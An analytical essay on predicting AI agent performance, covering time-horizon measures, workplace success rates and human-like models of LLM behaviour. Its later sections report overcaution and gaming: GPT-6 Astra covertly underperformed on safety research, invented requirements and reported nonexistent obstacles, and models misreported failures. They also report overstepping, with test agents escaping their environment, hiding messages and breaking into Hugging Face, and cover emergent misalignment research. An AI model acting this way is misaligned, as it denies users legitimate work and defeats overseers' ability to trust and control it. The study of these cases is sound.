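METR also measures what agents can do alone. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve relating each model's success to the time people had needed. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Length here means human working time, so a model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task much faster than a person would.

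In their November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the longest horizon for any public model was 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon had been about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is roughly consistent with the 3.6-month figure given that the tasks changed.

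A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* found the same rate early in 2026 and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

Horizons for the best models are uncertain, partly because few test tasks are long enough to challenge them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. Horizons also depend on which tasks are used. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that by the end of 2026 agents were unlikely to still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. The best public models have a horizon of 27 hours on the new tasks, so they still fail almost half the time on 24-hour ones, but they might well pass the older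 tasks that the forecast was based on.

### A half-life for success

Few users would accept a 50% success rate for work they don't plan to check. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a simple way to estimate horizons for higher success rates in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, and that one failure ruins the task. This is the same idea as a constant error rate per move in the Tower of Hanoi. Success then falls like the radioactivity of a sample, halving with each additional T50, the 50% horizon:

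P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Solving for the length that an agent completes with probability q gives

t = T50 × log₂(1/q)

For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the formula gives:

| Success rate the user wants | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

An agent that can do three or four days' work half the time could therefore be dependable only for tasks of less than half an hour. Task lengths at every success rate grow at the same pace, so if they kept doubling every 3.6 months, 99% success on eight-hour tasks would be about 16 months away.

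The formula fitted METR's early data fairly well, but it has done worse since. METR's published figures for three Claude models show the change:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon from the formula | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

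The last row uses METR's February 2026 estimate, which later fell to about 12 hours. Uncertainty about the 50% horizon doesn't explain the gap, because even a 50% horizon of only 5 hours would give an 80% horizon of more than an hour and a half under the formula. A user who relied on the formula would have trusted Opus 4.6 with tasks several times too long.

### Why the formula fails

OpenAI's own workplace provides a separate check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help:

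| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks in the second row are about twice as long. If the chance of failure per hour were constant, completing one would be like completing two shorter tasks in a row, so the success rate would be the square of the rate in the row above. That would be 5% in March and 21% in October, but the actual rates were much higher.

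The formula overestimates success on short tasks. From a success rate of 46% on tasks of about three hours, it predicts 80% success on tasks of about 52 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reached 80% only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allowed for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

Large differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length would produce this pattern. Suppose tasks are split evenly between hard ones, with a half-life of one hour, and easy ones, with a half-life of 60 hours. Average success is then 55% at three hours and 47% at six. A single half-life would instead give 30% at six hours, the square of 55%. At six hours, the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so almost all its successes are on easy ones, which it would also complete if they were longer.

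Results from repeated attempts support this explanation. METR's older test had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes, four of them reliably, and never solved the other five. If it had made six attempts at each task, with a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would be expected to fail all six on fewer than one of the 19 tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) found that failures clustered similarly on much shorter tasks using the web framework Rails. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 21 tasks three times each and succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs. It never solved one of the tasks, which accounted for three of the five failures.

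Ord's formula is still a useful warning that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to which tasks an agent can do reliably. But a user who has seen an agent succeed several times at a kind of task has better evidence than the task's length.

### One laboratory, many success rates

OpenAI's results also vary with the kind of work. Its report gives rates for monitoring, launching and serving, and two news articles, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, give the others:

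| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Some of these categories are broader than others, and they may overlap. But the success rates in the top and bottom rows differ by 54 percentage points, while doubling the length of a task lowered October's success rate by only 11. Knowing the kind of work would therefore have helped a researcher predict success more than knowing roughly how long it would take. Length may explain part of the gap, since checking on a training run probably takes less time than rewriting a serving system.

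The rise in the success rate since March may not all come from better models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. They could raise the rate by learning what agents do well and choosing those tasks, or lower it by trying more ambitious work as the models improve.

An agent that fails more than half of its longer tasks can still be very useful. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports an OpenAI survey in which 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Researchers can step in when an agent gets stuck, and they can run several at once. The 46% figure covers only work that agents finished alone, so it understates their value to someone who supervises them. But supervision takes time,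 and TechRadar reports that work that looked finished often needed substantial correction.

### Missing context

Naam points out that 80% success on 16-minute tasks is far below METR's result. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam concludes that charts of these time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

Part of the difference comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and someone who knows the code well may finish up to ten times faster. A four-hour task in METR's test could therefore take an OpenAI researcher less than half an hour. The tasks also differ, and Witkin, a critic of the measure, quotes METR's own list of differences in *Against the METR graph*. A program can score every task, none involves working with other agents, few require careful use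 of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake.

METR's tasks also have to make sense to someone who has never seen them before. A user can apply the same standard by asking whether a competent stranger, with only the agent's files and instructions, could do the job and know when it was finished. If so, a published time horizon is a reasonable guide. The jobs in the 2025 trial often failed this test because they depended on the programmers' knowledge of what their projects would accept, which the AI lacked.

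Giving an agent more files doesn't always solve the problem. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks that require a model to find relevant information among thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. That standard is strict, since a model that met each of 20 independent requirements 85% of the time would meet all of them only 4% of the time. The kind of error matters more to a user. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources, and a reviewer who knows only the obvious requirements would miss those errors too.

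### Judgment, and an employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against what they would require of an employee. In October the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The requirements they missed may have been the hardest, so they may have done less than 65% of the work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

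A model doing research needs judgment even when every step runs without error. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A program could easily have confirmed that the experiment had run and that the percentage was correct, but catching the mistake required someone to notice that the result was too strange to accept.

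Models did better on clearly defined coding and data analysis than on work that required learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even with many of Epoch's charts as examples. But it was good enough at basic charts that Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

In November Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, a large difference that Epoch's index of general capability would not have predicted, since the two models roughly tie on it. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people,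 so a model's opinion of its own report is a poor substitute for reading it.

A longer test had a similar result. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' attempts and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When their own automated reviews found problems, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both attempts ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. The test covered only two projects, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' logs record the unspent budget and the instructions the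 agents ignored, so this evidence doesn't depend on the reviewers' taste.

### A rewrite of half a million lines

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, completed a very large programming project in 11 days. It moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from about 535,000 lines of the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. This success suggests that length and scale are not the main obstacles for agents.

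If a person would have needed 1,000 hours, which is surely too low, Ord's formula gives an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours less than one chance in 100 billion of success. The formula fails here because an error in one file doesn't have to ruin the project. Agents can find and fix mistakes by comparing the new program with the old one, which shows what each part should do. The engineer could also step in, so the project is weak evidence about what Claude can do alone.

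*I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions other cases from early 2026, in which agents wrote a web browser and a compiler and ported a large game. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' time horizons suggested. All the projects were very well specified. The size of a similar project therefore matters less than whether it divides into parts that software can check separately.

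A large project can also succeed because the goal is loose. Anthropic asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system from an empty folder, and over 1,000 copies of the model worked on it for eight days, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The system starts on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and an installer. But many different systems would have satisfied the request, while a company replacing software its customers already use has much less freedom. Anthropic also chose this example to publicize a new model.

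### How the verifiability rule did

Several of these findings fit Karpathy's rule that models improve fastest where a program can check the result. METR's longest time horizons are on checkable tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. When Epoch tested models on its own work, they also did better on clearly defined tasks.

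OpenAI's breakdown is harder to reconcile with the rule. Software can test and time the code that serves models, yet agents completed only 25% of that work. They did much better at answering technical questions and at communication, which are harder to score automatically. Ranking these tasks by verifiability alone would have put some of them in nearly the opposite order.

One possible reply is that serving code depends on a company's private systems, which differ from the environments in which models practiced. That may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact. Karpathy's rule is also mainly about how fast models improve, and we can't measure that from a single set of rates. The rule does suggest that in OpenAI's next report, success at writing serving code should rise faster than success at communication.

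Models don't always get good results in research, even when their work can be scored automatically and without error. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task from a public contest in which anyone can time the result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5% and 1%, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. METR's uncertain estimate is that people in the contest spend roughly $2,500 for each 1%. The models started from a version that volunteers had already improved dozens of times, so few easy gains remained. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's gains.

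Karpathy's full rule accounts for this because it also requires that a model can make many attempts using few resources. A model can try thousands of bug fixes with the resources needed for a few training experiments. Someone who remembered only the part about automatic scores would have overestimated the agents in both tests.

Work that passes an automatic check may also not be good enough for the people who need it. SWE-bench is a widely used test in which models fix real faults in open-source software, and a fix counts if the project's tests pass. Maintainers who reviewed passing fixes rejected about half of them for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). A user who only needs the tests to pass can rely on such a score, but a maintainer would have to expect about half as many usable fixes.

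The length of a task and the ease of checking it do not predict every failure. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on a coding task framed as safety research than on a matched task framed as improving capabilities.

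## Treating the model like a person

On the human-like view, users should reason about LLMs as a manager would about an employee. If an employee did a task worse when the instructions presented it as safety research, the manager would suspect that they disliked the work. Knowing how hard the task is doesn't help anyone predict that a model will do this. The view could be most useful where the other views offer little help, such as in predicting whether a model will flatter the user, hide a problem or try harder when encouraged.

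### How a text predictor could have a character

In the essay answering Halvar Flake, Goedecke argues that post-training gives a model a personality, because it narrows the output to the kind of text one person might write. An assistant can then give the same kind of answers across hundreds of conversations, so it is informative to say that GPT-4o is more obsequious than o3, another OpenAI model.

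Treating a model like a person suggests that if it overpraises a user's poem, it will probably overpraise the user's business plan too. Mollick's experiment with the guacamole company fits this prediction, since each model rated the idea fairly consistently but ratings differed widely between models.

Just over a year later, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke made the stronger claim that treating AIs as human-like predicts their behavior much better than treating them as stochastic parrots. The AIs don't have to be conscious for this to work. People usefully say that a company "wants" something, and saying that the chess program Stockfish is protecting its king explains a move better than saying that it multiplied some numbers. Goedecke is recommending Dennett's intentional stance. One resulting forecast is that agents with a shared problem will organize themselves much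 as people would.

Marks and colleagues predict the effects of training by asking what sort of character would reply to a request the way the model is being trained to. They expect the Assistant to become more like that character in other situations. For example, a person who uses archaic bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and a model trained to use those names began to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

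Their persona selection model also makes predictions that someone could still test. For example, a developer who wants an assistant to keep its instructions secret could train it to say that it can't reveal them, or to claim falsely that it doesn't know them. Marks and colleagues expect training on the false claim to make the assistant more willing to lie about other things.

The view is less helpful for predicting mistakes. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself, which people rarely do. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an actor with inconsistent stage directions, and guess that it was portraying a knowledgeable assistant who also answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. For miscounted letters, they compare the model to a novelist whose character says that water boils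 at 50°C because the novelist doesn't know better. Both explanations may be right, but a user couldn't have used either to predict which questions would cause trouble. Defenders of the view can also attribute any strange behavior to a poor portrayal unless they say beforehand what would count against the view.

### Politeness, tips and threats

Many people say "please" to a chatbot, and some promise it money or threaten it. If a model responds to such treatment as an employee might, the quality of its answers should change.

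In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini questions from GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, asking each question 100 times with each wording. One wording began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy on single questions differed by up to 60 percentage points between these two, but politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the differences balanced out over the whole set.

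With 100 attempts per wording, a difference of 60 points is far too large to be luck. The model was probably reacting to the exact words, in ways nobody can guess in advance, rather than to good manners. A person who worked harder when asked politely would tend to do better on most questions. Removing the instruction on formatting the answer lowered accuracy more consistently than changing the tone did.

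Other studies of politeness have had conflicting results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in English, Chinese and Japanese in which rude prompts tended to make several models do worse, while exaggerated politeness did not reliably help. In a 2025 study, rude prompts slightly improved GPT-4o's results on multiple-choice questions. A user who knew only one of these results would have wrongly predicted the other.

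Promising money seems to make no difference. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about money | 68.5% |
| No payment | 68.1% |
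| 50 cents for each correct answer | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", no payment | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", 50 cents for each correct answer | 68.6% |

For most combinations of model and task, the bonus changed the result by no more than two answers in 20, and gains were about as common as losses. The experiment could have missed an average effect of about a point, but an effect that small would hardly matter to a user.

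Belotti and colleagues go too far when they say that a model has no effort to adjust because every question sets off a fixed process that the prompt can't change. Reasoning models write more before some answers than others, and GPT-6 Astra did less of a task when the task's stated purpose changed. It is safer to conclude only that offering a bonus doesn't help on tasks like these.

Threats and insults have done no better. Anand tried fear, shaming, bullying, praise and a $500 reward on 40 models. Only adding "Think step by step" raised overall accuracy, by 3.5 percentage points, and even that could have been chance (p ≈ 0.06). In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), adding expressions of emotion to prompts changed accuracy by less than 2% for every emotion.

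The same kind of reasoning works better for predicting whether a model will agree to a request. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) used persuasion techniques that work on people to ask GPT-4o-mini for things it normally refuses. It complied 72.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% without the techniques. The wording of a request can change whether a model agrees to do something it can do, but flattery won't help it answer a science question that is beyond its ability.

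### Telling the model that it is an expert

Many guides recommend starting a prompt with a role, such as "You are an expert mathematician". *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 such roles on six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, average accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one.

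Another model rated written answers on a ten-point scale. Expert roles raised the average rating by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science questions, but lowered it by 0.65 for programming. The science role added no knowledge, but it made the answers more structured, and the rating model rated that format higher. In one example, a small model correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least three with two dice, but got it wrong when told to be a mathematician.

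The role that worked best, "Safety Monitor", raised the share of harmful requests that models refused on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%, so a role can have a large effect on behavior even when it does not improve knowledge.

These were mostly small open models. Unlike the others, models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got better ratings for reasoning, programming and science with almost any role. For them, a matching expert role helped no more than a random one. Hu and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt helped, regardless of its content. Jo's car wash experiment also found no benefit from an expert role. Users can therefore reasonably ask for an expert's tone or format, but they shouldn't expect this to make the facts more accurate.

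### Encouraging a model to attempt a hard problem

Encouragement might also help when a model can solve a problem but gives up, or solves an easier one, because it expects to fail. In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, Goedecke argues that a main obstacle to solving hard problems is a model's pessimism about its own abilities. He advises users to insist on the original problem and reassure the model that it is more capable than it thinks.

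A few cases are encouraging. Enterprise DNA, a software vendor, reports that Anthropic researchers got Claude past a difficult cryptography problem by telling it that it was really smart and should try. OpenAI published the prompt behind one of its mathematical proofs, and according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the prompt includes unusual tricks for coaxing a model to work on the problem. But a successful prompt doesn't show which of its sentences were necessary.

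A pep talk also gives the model another try. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, then after a failure, at least one of four more independent attempts will succeed 59% of the time, even without encouragement. To find out whether kind words help, a user would need to compare them with a plain "Try again", using several problems and starting each attempt from the same point in the conversation. None of these reports includes such a comparison.

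Goedecke's claim also seems to conflict with the results of Barkan and colleagues, who found that models were overconfident about short programming tasks. Both could be right, because training text describes famous open problems as unsolved, so a model might underestimate its chances on those while overestimating them on routine work. If so, encouragement is worth trying when a model declines to attempt a problem or quietly substitutes an easier one, but is less promising when it has confidently given a wrong answer.

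### Bad code and bad character

The best-known evidence for the persona selection model comes from a 2025 experiment. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws that nobody had asked for. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the model then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code didn't do this, nor did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

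Few people seem to have expected this result. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) calls it surprising, and so do Marks and colleagues, who see no apparent connection between writing insecure code and wanting to harm people. The persona selection model dates from 2026, so it explains the result after the fact, although Marks and colleagues say that others had discussed the same general idea since 2022.

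The explanation is that the training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character. Bayes' rule shows how this could work:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | request, character) × P(character)

Suppose the model starts 98% sure that the Assistant is helpful and 2% sure that it is malicious (all numbers here are invented). A helpful assistant adds a security flaw to 1% of programs and a malicious one to 50%. After one flawed program, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to about 51%. If the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would have written it equally often, and the probability would have stayed at 2%. This matches what happened with the teaching examples.

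But the result depends on which characters one considers. A careless programmer also writes insecure code. If the model starts with probabilities of 88% for a helpful assistant, 10% for a careless one and 2% for a malicious one, and the careless assistant adds flaws as often as the malicious one, then after one flawed program the probability is 73% for careless and only 15% for malicious. Someone using the persona selection model beforehand could reasonably have forecast sloppy work in other areas, without malice.

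Evidence from inside the model suggests that character plays a part. Marks and colleagues describe a study of GPT-4o that found a "toxic persona" feature, which was more active after this kind of training. Researchers could increase or reduce the bad behavior by strengthening or weakening the feature. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text.

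*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow training erodes the good behavior learned in post-training. The teaching examples are a problem for this explanation, because they contained much the same code and should have caused similar erosion. The effect is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that results depend on which model judges the answers and where researchers set the thresholds, and that a model that has merely become less capable can look misaligned.

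Companies that train a model on their own documents or code should also test how it behaves on unrelated requests. The persona selection model suggests checking for other things that a person who wrote that material would be likely to do.

### Less work on safety research

OpenAI's study of GPT-6 Astra is a more recent test. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that when the model worked on safety research, it added unnecessary requirements, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project had made no progress for days until the team switched to another model.

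The researchers measured the effect with pairs of programming tasks. The code in each pair was technically identical, and only the names, comments and documentation differed, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. One version presented the work as safety research and the other as research on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed essentially the same share of both.

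The researchers then removed some of Astra's attempts and measured the gap again:

| Attempts included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Excluding open refusals | 5 |
| Also excluding stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also excluding any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

This pattern fits the behavior of a reluctant employee well. The gap was mostly in attempts where the model's reasoning expressed some ethical doubt, even briefly. When the researchers told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by half, according to OpenAI statements quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. But removing the attempts with doubts can't prove that the doubts caused the poor work, because those attempts may have differed in other ways.

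But the human-like view could also have led to the opposite forecast. Neel Nanda, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that a well-intentioned model would have told the user that it didn't want to help. Someone who thought of Astra as a conscientious colleague would have expected an open refusal. To forecast what happened, they would have had to know that Astra tended to hide its reluctance and that Sol didn't.

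Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, offers an explanation that doesn't assume the model has a character. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and safety research often resembles those requests, but not closely enough to trigger a refusal, so the model may do poor work instead. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, which also suggests that training is the cause. OpenAI found that one automatic grader gave somewhat higher scores for underperforming without saying so than for either refusing or doing the whole task, but couldn't show that this caused the gap.

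A track record would have misled users. Sol had shown no gap, and when OpenAI launched Astra in September, it reported a test of whether models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol, without its usual safeguards, had done so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The test was good evidence about overstepping, but Astra's problem turned out to be doing too little.

Mowshowitz notes that the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had already looked for signs of a similar problem, models sabotaging safety research. People usually feared that a model would do this strategically, to protect its own goals or those of later models. OpenAI found no evidence of such a strategy and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. It was right to test for the behavior, though its cause may not be the one people feared.

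Another warning came in September from a user who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. The user reported that Astra put subtle mistakes into videos for the institute but worked well on videos for a youth arts charity. This was one person's impression, and the user admitted disliking OpenAI. But comparing the same kind of work for two purposes was a sensible way to look for the problem, and OpenAI later made a similar comparison with better controls.

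A user who suspects reluctance can also test for it by removing the stated purpose from a harmless task or giving the task to another company's model. Asking the model whether it held anything back is less reliable. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

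### Did the agents form "civilizations"?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, exchanged messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later described the agents as three secret "civilizations" that rose and fell in turn. By September, his description had started an argument about whether such language helps to understand or predict what agents do.

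Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* collects some of the reactions. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said that agents follow their code as water flows down a slope. Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, said the agents had no evil intent and were solving the problem that developers had repeatedly trained them to solve. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who had helped Patel with his research, replied that the agents aren't human, but it is extremely hard to describe the events without human terms.

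In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, the philosopher Costa (2026) attributes this difficulty partly to grammar. Sentences need a subject, so people who describe a model's output tend to assume that someone produced it. She argues that researchers who call these systems "agents" assume agency and then believe they have discovered it. This is a good reason to base tests on what a model does, as OpenAI did when it counted completed items in matched tasks, because those counts don't depend on whether anyone calls the model reluctant.

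In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport stresses that an agent is only a simple program calling an LLM in a loop. He warns against treating the model's written reasoning as a record of its motives, because that reasoning may be unrelated to how the model reached its answer and may borrow from science fiction. Marks and colleagues also accept that models borrow from stories in their training data, but they draw a different lesson. When they made Claude Opus 4 begin a sentence about its "secret goal", it continued with "making paperclips", a standard example from stories about dangerous AI. They conclude that stories shape the Assistant's character, which could affect what it does.

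Newport's description of an agent is accurate, but it didn't lead him to expect that unrelated programs would begin leaving messages for each other, which he called the "most unexpected" part of what happened. He later added a correction about the model's training. Developers had reportedly tuned it to cooperate, which might make the messages somewhat expected.

Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* puts more weight on training. It calls the agents a "stochastic flock" and points out that OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, then given it tasks with no known solution. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the test, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks helped cause the behavior. But someone who takes the human-like view could reply that some students also cheat only on questions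 they can't answer.

The 1,200 agents in the essay were one model running 1,200 times, so they were likely to share the same mistakes. Someone who thinks of a team of agents as a team of people may expect them to catch each other's errors more often than they do.

Goedecke replies that the human-like view explains the agents' social behavior with a single idea. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, some planned while others carried out the plans, and some argued or refused to take part. He says that anyone who sees only a computer program needs a new theory for each behavior. But people both cooperate and refuse to cooperate, so the human-like view can explain either result after the fact and doesn't rule out much. Goedecke also says that anyone who expects stochastic parrots to act like the people whose text they learned from already holds the human-like view. If so, both sides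 would make the same forecasts, and a user would have no reason to choose between them.

Goedecke has a slightly better case than his opponents on earlier forecasts. He writes that people on the human-like side arguably predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, while skeptics were still mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025. He concedes that the comparison is partly unfair, because a skeptic can be wrong about what AI will be able to do and still be right that it isn't like a person. He also doesn't quote a forecast of when or under what conditions such agents would appear. *Models Don't Go Rogue* says that nobody should have been surprised, but it appeared after the event and cites no earlier prediction of its own.

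The two sides could still make conflicting forecasts. If cooperation comes mainly from human text, agents should pass notes even when developers haven't trained them to collaborate. If it comes mainly from that training, removing the training should largely stop the notes. A reader of Newport's post suggested a more specific forecast. The agents' messages suggested that they expected a scorer to check how they had found their answers. If that belief drove their actions, agents that thought only the answer counted should skip many of the steps these agents took to hide their methods. A developer could ask each side to write down what it expects, then run both experiments in a closed environment.
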